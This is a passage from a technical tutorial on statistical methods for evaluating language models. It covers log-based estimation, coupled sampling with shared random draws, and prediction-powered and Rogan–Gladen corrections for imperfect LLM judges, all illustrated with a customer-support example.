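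A larger log could make the log-only method worse. With 100 experimental records and strong self-selection, the log-only method beat the experiment-only method when the log had 2,000 records but lost to it when the log had 20,000. The experiment-only result doesn't depend on the log, so the log-only method must have become worse. But most gaps between methods were small.

### Tests on summaries and code

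The second test replaced the formula with a language model's ratings of faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. It covered 48 articles and 20 summarisation systems. The researchers invented four types of user who weighted the ratings differently, and simulated both the log and the experiment by sampling from the stored summaries. With 2,000 logged records and a smooth average of the ratings as the outcome, the regrets on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

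| Estimator | 20 experimental labels | 200 experimental labels |
|---|---|---|
| CVCI | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Grounded | 0.0200 | 0.0133 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Representation | 0.0330 | 0.0184 |

The log was most useful when experimental labels were scarce. With 200 labels, the experiment-only method did slightly better than the others, but the margin means little. Each run had only about ten test articles, and sampling variation can apparently shift a result by more than the gaps between the four best methods with 200 labels. For example, the experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 labels was 0.0140 instead of 0.0170 when the log grew to 20,000 records.

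Across all 48 settings, CVCI's regret averaged 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log-only and Grounded methods and 8.8% for the experiment-only method. But when the researchers replaced the smooth average outcome with one close to a pass-or-fail threshold, the experiment-only method had lower average regret than CVCI, 0.038 against 0.042.

The coding test shows more clearly why the outcome matters. It used stored patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and varied how much the outcome depended on fixing the issue rather than on qualities such as a small, focused patch. The representation method's regret was 0.0039 lower than that of the better of CVCI and the log-only method when the fix had no weight, but 0.0415 higher when it had full weight. The representation method described patches using statistics such as their size,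 which contained little information about whether a patch worked. Even in this test, the two best methods were within 0.0015 of each other in 20 of the 25 settings.

The doubly robust correction didn't always help either. In estimates of each summarisation system's average value, it reduced the log-only method's typical error from 0.048 to 0.031 with 800 experimental labels, but raised the experiment-only method's from 0.109 to 0.250 with 100 labels. Those 100 labels left only about five for each of the 20 systems, so the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias.

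No family is best in every setting because a company can't know in advance how biased its log is, or whether the log contains the features that determine its outcome. Both questions matter less with more randomised labels. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision in a live randomised test.

### Conversations and other failures

The assumptions can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. If B is slower and customers give up waiting, the model affects the outcome through something other than its text. The same happens if customers can see the model's name and rate a familiar one more generously. If the company wants to evaluate a third model that often asks a clarifying question, and A and B never do, the experiment has no outcomes for such replies.

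The most serious failure occurs in conversations, which is why Jin and Syrgkanis restrict the theorem to single replies. If a hurried customer writes a curt second message, the model's next reply depends on that message, so the hidden state (the customer's hurry) now influences the text. Adding the customer's messages to the stored context doesn't solve the problem, because those messages are partly reactions to the first model. A customer who wrote "I can't find that menu" was answering model A, and the message makes no sense after a first reply from model B that never mentioned a menu.

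Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, make the same criticism of benchmarks with scripted or replayed user turns, which fix the history before the tested model has responded. They instead simulate a user who reacts to each reply while following a hidden specification of needs and constraints. The nine models they tested passed between 43% and 60% of 490 scenarios. Human auditors checked 100 specifications and found 87% acceptable on all three criteria. The audit supports the design of the scenarios but does not show that real customers would react as the simulated ones did.

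A simulated user may also have learned only how people respond to the old model. *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of shopping assistants, therefore proposes testing simulators on a system that behaves differently from those that produced their training data. A simulator needs to pass this test before a company uses it to evaluate a new model. If it hasn't passed, the company can assign each customer at random to one model for the whole conversation and measure the outcome at the end. This gives a valid comparison, but without the extra precision of replay.

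### Giving models the same random draws

Replay removes differences between prompts but not the randomness of sampling. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reduces this noise by giving the models the same random numbers.

One standard way to sample from a model's next-token probabilities, p, is to draw a random number g for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and then choose

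the token with the largest value of log p + g

Each model, taken alone, still picks every token with its usual probability. Coupling only means that both models use the same values of g.

In the support example, the choice between a short and a long reply can stand for a single token. Suppose g is 0.5 for "short" and 0 for "long". Model A's totals are 0.28 for short and −1.61 for long, so it writes a short reply. B's are −1.11 and −0.22, so it writes a long one. If g for "short" is 2 instead, both write short replies. Over many draws, the pairs of replies occur in these proportions:

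| A's reply | B's reply | Independent draws | Shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 16% | 20% |
| Long | Long | 16% | 20% |
| Short | Long | 64% | 60% |
| Long | Short | 4% | 0% |

A still writes short replies 80% of the time and B 20%. But on any draw where B writes a short reply, A does too, because B gives long replies a higher probability. This property, called counterfactual stability, means that changing the model cannot switch the choice to a token whose probability has fallen relative to that of the original choice.

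The benefit follows from the variance of the difference between two scores:

variance with independent draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of the scores under shared draws

Suppose two models answer a true-or-false question correctly 70% and 65% of the time. The expected difference in their scores is five points whether the random draws are independent or shared. With independent draws, the difference has a variance of 0.4375. With shared draws, the better model is right whenever the other is, so the scores differ only 5% of the time and the variance falls to 0.0475. Shared draws therefore need about a ninth as many samples for the same precision.

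Sharing random numbers helps less with longer answers, because once two models have written different words, they are continuing different texts and the shared numbers do less to keep their outputs similar. The proofs of Corvelo Benz and colleagues cover single-token answers, and their main test used multiple-choice questions in college computer science. In that test, sharing draws reduced the number of samples needed to compare Llama models with one and three billion parameters by 40%, and by up to 75% for more similar pairs. On mathematics and programming problems, it again helped to compare similar models but made essentially no difference for dissimilar ones. The method also requires control of the sampler and a common vocabulary of tokens, so it suits a developer comparing versions of one model better than a company choosing between two suppliers.

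Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, tested coupling on a small Qwen model and three versions of it from successive stages of further training. Sharing token draws reduced the standard error of the judged gains by 12% to 17% compared with independent draws, so the same precision required roughly 23% to 32% fewer samples.

They did better by coupling whole replies, which reduced the standard error to between 0.72 and 0.77 of its value under independent sampling. This method draws a reply from the original model and keeps it as the new model's reply with probability min(1, w), where w is the reply's importance weight. If it rejects the reply, it draws another from those that the new model writes more often than the original does.

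When the two models give identical replies, the scores cancel in the difference, so the replies don't need to be judged. After ten training steps, skipping them removed 60% to 80% of the judging left after ordinary deduplication. After 250 steps it removed only about 6%, because the models by then seldom gave identical replies.

*Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026) extends the idea to live experiments. If two policies would take the same action for the same customer, one observed outcome can be used to evaluate both. The customer must match as well as the action, because the policies may take the same action with different kinds of customer.

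Evaluators should share random numbers between models but not between questions, because adding questions does not average out an error that all the questions share. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that using one seed for a whole multiple-choice test pushed a model towards the same answer letters throughout a run. The shares of A, B, C and D varied between runs 11.8 times as much as they would by chance, compared with 1.03 times with independent draws.

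### Why coupling can change a ranking

Coupling leaves the difference in average scores unchanged, but it can change a win rate, which depends on how the replies are paired. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common questions, each with one good and one bad answer:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good answer to the first question | 40% | 48% | 50% |
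| Chance of a good answer to the second question | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Average | 70% | 69% | 69.5% |
| Average win rate, independent draws | 15.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Average win rate, shared draws | 5.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Model 1 ranks last with independent draws and first with shared draws. Only the shared-draw ranking matches the average quality of the answers. The reversal depends on giving no credit for ties. If a tie counts as half a win and answers are either good or bad, win rates rank the models by average quality, so Model 1 comes first with either kind of draw. With graded scores, counting a tie as half a win does not always remove the problem.

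The effect also appeared when the researchers had GPT-4o compare answers to 500 questions from Chatbot Arena. With independent draws, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it shared first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared draws, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, the original ranked first alone, and ties between the two rose by 24%. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that the quantity a pairwise judge measures can depend on how the draws are coupled. A company that uses shared draws should therefore compare average scores if it can, and otherwise report how it paired the replies.

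### A biased judge after replay and coupling

Suppose the support company replays both models on the same 10,000 tickets with shared draws, and the models write identical text whenever they choose the same length. On 40% of tickets the replies match and the judge's verdicts cancel. On the other 60%, A writes a short reply and B a long one, which is 20 points more likely to pass but ten points less likely to resolve the ticket:

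Judge's estimate of B's lead = 0.6 × 20 = +12 points

True difference in resolution = 0.6 × (−10) = −6 points

Shared draws narrow the 95% interval from [+10.7, +13.3] to about [+11.0, +13.0]. The company has removed every difference in prompts and much of the random variation, but the estimate is still wrong, and the narrower interval makes the company more confident in it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their method, which exactly reproduces the results of scoring every reply but does not establish that the scores match human preferences.

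If the company runs a randomised experiment but records the judge's verdict as the outcome, the theorem identifies only each model's average verdict. The summarisation test has this limitation because its outcomes were a language model's ratings, while the coding test could use program tests to establish whether a patch worked. To learn whether A resolves more tickets, the support company needs to observe what happened to at least some of them.

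## Correcting judge scores with a labelled sample

The support company can remove the judge's error from model B's average if it observes a modest number of B's true outcomes. Suppose it lets B answer 200 tickets picked at random and waits seven days to see which stay resolved. It also replays B on 10,000 other tickets and records only the judge's verdicts. The 200 tickets are the labelled sample, and here the reference label is the outcome itself. A typical sample looks like this:

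| | Resolved | Not resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the reply | 94 | 58 | 152 |
| Judge failed the reply | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The judge passed 76% of the replies, and B resolved 62% of the tickets. The judge's verdict is almost useless for predicting whether B resolved a given ticket, because B resolved 61.8% of the tickets whose replies passed and 62.5% of those whose replies failed. The three standard corrections all estimate a resolution rate of 62% from these data, but their standard errors range from 3.4 percentage points to more than 200.

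### Adding the average residual

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the average residual to the average score:

V̂(PPI) = (1/N) Σⱼ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)

The first sum covers the N tickets that have only a score, and the second covers the n labelled ones. The residual is +1 for the 30 tickets that the judge failed but that stayed resolved, −1 for the 58 that it passed but that did not stay resolved, and 0 for the rest. The average residual is (30 − 58)/200, or −14 points, and adding it to the judge's pass rate of 76% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

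This is the doubly robust estimator with the judge's score as the prediction. Every importance weight is 1 because the labels come from B itself. The estimator's expected value is E[S] + E[Y − S] = E[Y], however bad the judge is. This requires only that the labelled tickets are a random sample from the same population as the others. If staff had picked 200 easy tickets for the trial, the average residual would measure the judge's error on easy tickets only.

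The two averages come from separate tickets, so their variances add:

SE² = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n = 0.1824/10,000 + 0.4244/200

The standard error is 4.6 points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from 53% to 71%. The company would have got a more precise estimate from the 200 outcomes alone, without the judge. Their mean has a variance of 0.2356/200, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an interval from 55% to 69%.

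The reason lies in the variance of the residual:

Var(Y − S) = Var(Y) + Var(S) − 2 Cov(Y, S)

Subtracting the score reduces the noise only if twice the covariance between score and outcome exceeds Var(S). For the support judge the covariance is −0.003, so subtracting the score adds the judge's noise to the outcome's. Judging more tickets would barely help, because the 10,000 verdicts already contribute less than 1% of the variance.

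### Tuning the weight on the judge

A company can avoid this loss by choosing how much to rely on the judge. The tuned version of PPI, known as PPI++, is

V̂(λ) = Ȳ + λ(S̄_N − S̄_n)

where Ȳ and S̄_n are the average outcome and score in the labelled sample, and S̄_N is the average score on the other tickets. A weight of 0 gives the labels alone and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The bracket averages zero over repeated samples, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is lowest at

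λ* = Cov(Y, S) / [(1 + n/N) Var(S)]

and the standard error is then

SE² = [Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)]

where ρ is the correlation between score and outcome. For the support judge λ* is −0.02. The company in effect throws the verdicts away, and the standard error returns to 3.4 points.

A better judge should get a larger weight. Suppose another judge passes 90% of B's resolved tickets and fails 80% of the unresolved ones. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.71, the best weight is 0.70, and the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Without a judge, the company would need about 390 labels to get a standard error that small.

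In practice the company has to estimate the weight λ from the same few labels, and errors in that estimate add variance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses a version that chooses λ on one part of the labels and applies it to another. A rule of thumb, based on normally distributed data, is that with n labels the correlation must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2) for this version to beat using the labels alone. The threshold is 0.10 with 200 labels and 0.28 with 30. The support judge's correlation is −0.015, so even a tuned correction would do very slightly worse than leaving the judge out.

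Even a valid correction may not show which model is better. With 200 labels for each model and the weight tuned separately for each, the estimated difference between B and A would average −6 points, the true value, but its standard error would be 4.8 points. A typical interval would run from −15 to +3, which is too wide to choose between the models.

### Dividing out the judge's error rates

An older correction comes from epidemiology. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs a pass-or-fail judge and uses two rates: sensitivity, q₁, the share of resolved tickets that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, the share of unresolved tickets that it fails. The judge's overall pass rate p mixes correct passes with false ones:

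p = q₁V + (1 − q₀)(1 − V)

Solving for the value V gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

V̂(RG) = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The better judge passes 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 63.4% of B's replies, and the formula corrects this to (0.634 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 62%.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes resolved and unresolved tickets equally often. In the support company's sample, q₁ is 94/124 and q₀ is 18/76, so J is −0.005. The formula returns 62% if the judge passes exactly 76% of the other 10,000 tickets, but −134% if it passes 77% and 258% if it passes 75%.

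Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build an interval from the uncertainty in all three rates. With n₁ resolved and n₀ unresolved tickets in the labelled sample,

SE² = [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − V)² q₀(1 − q₀)/n₀ + V² q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ ] / J²

To make the interval reliable in small samples, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the counts behind the pass rate. In simulations with 200 labels, run 10,000 times at each of 21 true values, their 95% interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

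Dividing by J² inflates the variance even when the judge is good. For the better judge, the standard error is 3.5 points, slightly worse than with the labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to improve on the labels alone. At 90%, it helps only when the true value lies between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven current judges using human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met the conditions for beating the same number of human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those closest. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

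In exchange, the labelled sample doesn't need the same proportion of resolved tickets as the population, because the method estimates the two error rates separately. The company can label more of whichever type narrows the interval more. With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a pass rate of 50%, it would label about 1.7 unresolved tickets for each resolved one under the rule that Lee and colleagues derive. Choosing the mix is practical only if the company already has a pool of tickets with known outcomes.

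### Calibrating the score by regression

Regression replaces each score with the outcome it predicts. The company fits a function f on the labelled tickets by least squares and averages its predictions over all the tickets:

V̂(cal) = [1/(n + N)] Σ f(S)

With a pass-or-fail judge, f is the resolution rate among labelled tickets with the same verdict. The support company would assign 61.8% to each pass and 62.5% to each fail, giving an estimate of 0.76 × 61.8% + 0.24 × 62.5% ≈ 62%. If the judge passed 80% of the other tickets instead of 76%, the estimate would barely change, because the two predictions are almost the same. Regression multiplies a difference in pass rate by the small gap between the predictions, whereas Rogan–Gladen multiplies it by 1/J.

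When a judge's score can take more than two values, there is a choice of curve for predicting the outcome from the score. Linear calibration fits a straight line, f(S) = a + bS. Monotone regression, also called isotonic regression, allows any curve that never falls as the score rises. Its usual algorithm sorts the labelled tickets by score and pools neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower resolution rate. For example, if equal numbers of tickets scoring 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have resolution rates of 40%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the algorithm pools the groups scoring 2 and 3, predicts 55% for both and leaves the others unchanged. The replies that the support judge failed had a slightly higher resolution rate than those it passed, so the algorithm pools the two verdicts and predicts 62% for every ticket.

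Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a standard error for both curves. With c = N/(n + N),

SE² = Var(Y − c f(S))/n + Var(c f(S))/N

where the first variance is over the labelled tickets and the second over the rest. They prove that linear calibration and PPI with an unrestricted tuned weight give the same answer in large samples. Monotone regression does at least as well there as any other rising transformation of the score, and better if the true relationship is curved.

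These guarantees weaken when labels are few, because the curve is fitted to the same outcomes used to measure its errors. With 20 labels, nominal 95% intervals for monotone regression contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time. Refitting the curve without each ticket in turn raised this to between 91% and 93%, but made the intervals wider and the errors larger. For a very small sample, a straight line is safer.

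All of these methods are valid for the support company because its labels are a random sample of B's own tickets. The table shows the weaker condition that each one strictly needs, and its standard error with 200 labels and 10,000 judged tickets:

| Method | What must match between labelled and other tickets | Support judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | The average outcome | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
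| PPI | The average residual | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | Over 200 | 3.5 |
| PPI with a tuned weight | The average of Y − λS | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Regression | The average outcome at each score | 3.4 | 2.5 |

### Comparisons on real judges

The ordering in the table holds generally. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail labels and verdicts, the tuned weight achieves the lowest possible variance. In their simulations, with 2,000 items and 20 to 200 labels, tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When the judge was right 60% of the time on both passing and failing items, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times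 as wide as the tuned ones.

They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with between 414 and 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, a tenth of the votes served as labels and the methods had to recover the win rate. The nominal level was 90%:

| Method | Average width of the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
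| PPI with a tuned weight, regression, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | Close to 90% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

An interval 0.76 to 0.96 wide gives almost no information about a quantity between 0 and 1. The narrower intervals are less impressive than they look, because by the usual formula the 41 to 49 human votes in each labelled sample would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide without a judge. The experiment supports the tuned correction over the alternatives, but it gives no evidence that these judges reduced the number of human labels needed.

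Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the labelled sample has a different success rate from the tickets under evaluation, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Landesberg and Narayan found that it had the same advantage over their own regression method, which was otherwise more precise. This advantage matters when the labels come from another policy, but the tuned weight or regression is the better choice when the labelled sample is drawn at random from the candidate's own replies.

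Tuning the weight doesn't make a poor judge safe to use. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With separate labels for each model, Rogan–Gladen estimated the difference at −0.2 points (95% interval −64 to +53). Tuned PPI got the sign right but estimated +14.9, and its interval (+5.9 to +23.7) excluded the true difference. Across two judges and two label budgets, three of the four tuned PPI intervals missed the true value. The four appear to share one split of the questions, so an unlucky set of labels may explain all three misses. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity,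 specificity and J with their intervals, and weakening the conclusion when J is low instead of searching for an estimator that gives a more appealing answer.

PPI can make even larger errors when the judge's scores are on an arbitrary scale. Van der Laan and van der Laan estimated models' human win rates from 100 labels and the raw scores of several public evaluator models. Ordinary PPI had a mean squared error of 0.495, which corresponds to an error of about 70 percentage points. Using the labels alone gave 0.0014, or 3.8 points. Some of the evaluators' scores were evidently far outside the range from 0 to 1, and PPI subtracts scores from the outcomes without rescaling them.

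After linear calibration, the evaluators' scores no longer made the estimate worse, but they reduced the error by only 2.4% compared with using the labels alone. On a second benchmark, where the task was to identify correct answers, the reduction was 9.8%. Calibration corrected the scale of the scores, but they were still not very informative. The standard PPI package restricts λ to between 0 and 1, so it can't stretch scores that vary too little or reverse scores that are negatively correlated with the labels. Removing the restriction reduced the error in 29 of 30 tests on other datasets.

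### A ranking study with an A/B test

In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used PPI before a real launch and then measured what customers did. An Amazon shopping application in India had trouble with queries that mix Hindi and English. The team built two systems that rewrote queries before the search. T1 translated them and corrected mistakes. T2 also preserved Indian terms such as "kurti" and added rule-based corrections.

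The offline measure was Precision@K, the share of the top K results that are relevant. People labelled the results of 100 queries in two hours, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged those of 8,400 more. The judge scored single products, while the measure applies to a whole query, so the method computes the expected precision over all 2^K patterns of relevant and irrelevant results. For this measure the answer is simply the average of the K probabilities. The estimates for the top four results, counting partial matches as irrelevant, were:

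| | Existing search | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge, average probability | 74.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| 100 human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| PPI with λ = 0.95 | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Change in daily sales in the A/B test | – | +4.07% | +1.74% |

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) presents the A/B test as confirming the predicted order: T1 first, then T2, then the existing search. The published precision figures include a random shift for confidentiality, so only the differences between systems are meaningful.

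The human labels had already produced that order without the judge. Divekar and Majumder report six versions of the measure, for the top one, two and four results under a strict and a loose definition of relevance. The labels alone put T1 first in all six. The corrected estimates put T1 first in three and T2 first in the other three, by margins of 0.1 to 0.9 points, which are small for 100 labelled queries. So the test supports using relevance labels to predict sales in this application, but it doesn't show that adding the judge improved the decision. The evidence is also limited to one ranking of three systems.

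Their test on public shopping data isolates the judge's contribution better. With 30 labelled queries and 60,000 judged ones, Claude 3 Sonnet reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, the same reduction as labelling about 19 more queries. The judging cost $946. Claude 3 Haiku reduced the standard error to 3.86 for $79, equivalent to labelling about ten more. However, another comparison in the same paper, with the same numbers of labelled and judged queries, gives Sonnet a standard error of 4.45, no better than the labels alone, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

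### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

With unlimited judged tickets, the tuned correction is as precise as a labelled sample τ times as large, where

τ = 1/(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only a quarter of the labels, and saving half requires a correlation of 0.71. To bring B's standard error down to two points, the company would need about 590 labels with either no judge or the support judge, and about 300 with the better judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops this kind of calculation for expert ratings. It accepts replacing people with a model in low-stakes settings where the quality being rated is well defined, but not in areas such as safety or mental health.

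Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove two results about τ for pass-or-fail labels and verdicts. First, no unbiased estimator using the same labels and verdicts can beat PPI with the best weight. Second, ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement rate (the share of items on which its verdict matches the label) is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's success rate. In that case, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half, however many items it scores.

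Suppose a model succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and the judge agrees with the label on 90. In the best case, the judge fails all ten of the model's real failures, and its ten mistakes are successes that it also fails. Every task it passes is then a success, as are half of the 20 it fails. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, against 0.09 before judging, so τ is 1.8. In the worst case, the judge passes every task. It still agrees with the label 90% of the time, but the variance stays at 0.09 and τ is 1, so the judge saves no labels.

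The condition applies when evaluating new models that may be better than their judges, and there the raw scores can be misleading. Suppose the new models answer a set of true-or-false questions, and each is correct wherever the judge is and on some further questions too. Each further correct answer disagrees with the judge's, so better models get lower scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge ranks such models in exactly the reverse order. Labels are therefore necessary in this case, even though it is also where using a judge least reduces the number needed.

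Their measurements agree with the theorem. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, τ exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and was often well below 2. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, τ was below 2 for all six models. These judges are now old, but the theorem depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model, so it applies to judges and models of any generation.

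### Which assumptions offer a way out

The most useful way around the limit is a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates, which is possible when checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge errs ε times as often as the model fails, Dorner and colleagues raise the limit to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors as the model could in principle save three-quarters of the labels. The actual saving can be much smaller. In the support example, the better judge errs on 14% of tickets and B fails on 38%, so the limit is about 5.5, but τ is only 2. To save three-quarters of the labels, a judge would have to be right about 94% of the time on both resolved and unresolved tickets, which is difficult when the outcome depends on what a customer does in the following week.

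The limit of two holds unless the judge's errors are rarer than the rarer of the two outcomes. A low success rate doesn't remove the limit, even though a judge can easily agree with the label more often than a weak model succeeds, because swapping the names of success and failure changes neither the agreement rate nor ρ². If a coding agent gets only 10% of its changes merged, the theorem applies to its 90% rejection rate, and the limit holds unless the judge errs on fewer than 10% of changes.

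Graded scores help somewhat because they can reflect the judge's uncertainty. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, τ rose for every model they evaluated. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graded scores, but only for PPI, not for every unbiased estimator.

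The theorem also assumes that sampling is uniformly random and that the estimator uses no information about the prompt. A company could instead sample easy and hard tickets separately, or add features of the ticket and reply to the regression. Dorner and colleagues found that, for the strongest models, adding a judge to separate sampling still rarely gave more than a twofold gain. Extra features help only if they predict individual outcomes. In the support example, reply length is the only feature that matters, and it explains less than 1% of the variation in whether B resolves a ticket.

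Outside knowledge about the judge's errors can reduce or remove the need for new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate by maximum likelihood, with constraints on how bad the judge can be. The constraints add information, so the estimate can be more precise than the theorem allows, but it will be biased if the constraints are wrong. Reusing the judge's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier model requires no new labels, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the new model's replies.

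## Checking that a correction holds for a new model

The support company knows which of the thousands of tickets answered by model A stayed resolved. It has few such labels for model B, because getting each one means letting B answer a customer and waiting a week. The company would therefore like to learn the judge's errors from A's labels and apply the correction to B. That correction may not hold for B, because it describes the judge's errors on A's replies, and B writes different replies.

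### Applying A's correction to B

Suppose the company has so many labels for A that sampling error is negligible. A resolved 67.5% of the tickets whose replies passed and 68.9% of those whose replies failed. A regression calibration assigns these rates to B's replies, 76% of which pass:

0.76 × 67.5% + 0.24 × 68.9% = 67.8%

B's true value is 62%. The calibration has removed the judge's false twelve-point lead, but it puts B almost level with A's 68% and misses the six-point deficit. The reason becomes clear when the replies are split by length:

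| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| True resolution rate | 70.00% | 60.00% |
| Average prediction after calibration | 68.06% | 67.78% |
| Average residual | +1.94 points | −7.78 points |
| Share of A's replies | 80% | 20% |
| Share of B's replies | 20% | 80% |

The calibration is off by +1.94 points at one length and −7.78 points at the other. These errors cancel in A's mix (0.8 × 1.94 − 0.2 × 7.78 ≈ 0) but leave a net error of −5.8 points in B's mix (0.2 × 1.94 − 0.8 × 7.78).

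A calibration f transports to a policy π if its average residual there is zero:

E[Y(π) − f(S(π), X)] = 0

where X stands for any other features it uses, such as length. The left-hand side is also the policy's true value minus its calibrated estimate, so the estimate is unbiased exactly when transport holds. Landesberg and Narayan stress that transport can fail when both models answer identical prompts, because a new model changes the replies and the judge's errors depend on the replies. They also point out that the condition concerns only the average. A calibration can transport to a policy and still be wrong for groups of tickets within it, as A's calibration is for A itself.

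Each correction method takes a different quantity estimated on A and applies it to B. The table applies three of these methods to the support judge and to the better judge from the previous section, which passes 90% of resolved tickets and fails 80% of unresolved ones for both models. B's true value is 62% in every case.

| Correction learned on A | What it assumes is the same for B | Support judge | Better judge |
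|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | The average residual | 80% | 63.8% |
| Regression | The resolution rate for each verdict | 67.8% | 65.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | −748% | 62.0% |

With the support judge, PPI gives a less accurate estimate for B than no correction does. The judge understates A's pass rate by four points, so PPI adds four points to the judge's 76% pass rate for B, which is already fourteen points too high. Xiang and colleagues prove that the bias is the difference between the average residuals under the two policies, here 4 − (−14) = 18 points.

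The better judge makes the same errors on both models, yet regression still misses about half of the difference between them. With a pass-or-fail judge whose sensitivity and specificity don't change,

estimate for B − V(A) = slope × J × [V(B) − V(A)] = ρ² × [V(B) − V(A)]

where the slope is the difference between A's resolution rates for passes and fails, J is Youden's J, and ρ is the correlation between verdict and outcome on A's tickets. The better judge has a ρ² of 0.49, so regression turns a six-point deficit into a 2.9-point one. The resolution rate among passed replies depends partly on how often the model succeeds, so a calibration learned on A pulls every other model's estimate towards A's value.

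Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on 9,999 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The first answer won in about 51% of the test pairs. Their regression estimate was 14 points too low when they calibrated on a sample with 30% wins, and 14 points too high with 70% wins. Rogan–Gladen stayed within 0.7 points on average, but it can't correct for the support judge because that judge's sensitivity differs between A (64%) and B (75%).

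### Two repairs

The company can add length to the calibration by using A's labels to estimate a resolution rate for each combination of verdict and length. Those rates are 70% for short replies and 60% for long ones, whatever the verdict. Since 20% of B's replies are short and 80% are long, B's estimated resolution rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 60% = 62%.

It can also keep the faulty calibration and weight A's residuals to match B's mix, using the importance weights of 0.25 for short replies and 4 for long ones:

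67.8% + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1.94 − 0.2 × 4 × 7.78 = 62%

This is the doubly robust estimator again, with the calibrated score as its prediction. It works equally well with the raw verdicts. Their weighted average residual is −14 points, which lowers the estimate from 76% to 62%.

Neither repair makes labels from A as useful as labels from B. About 40 of 200 labelled tickets from A have long replies, and those 40 determine most of the estimate for B. That estimate's standard error is 6.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 200 labels from B.

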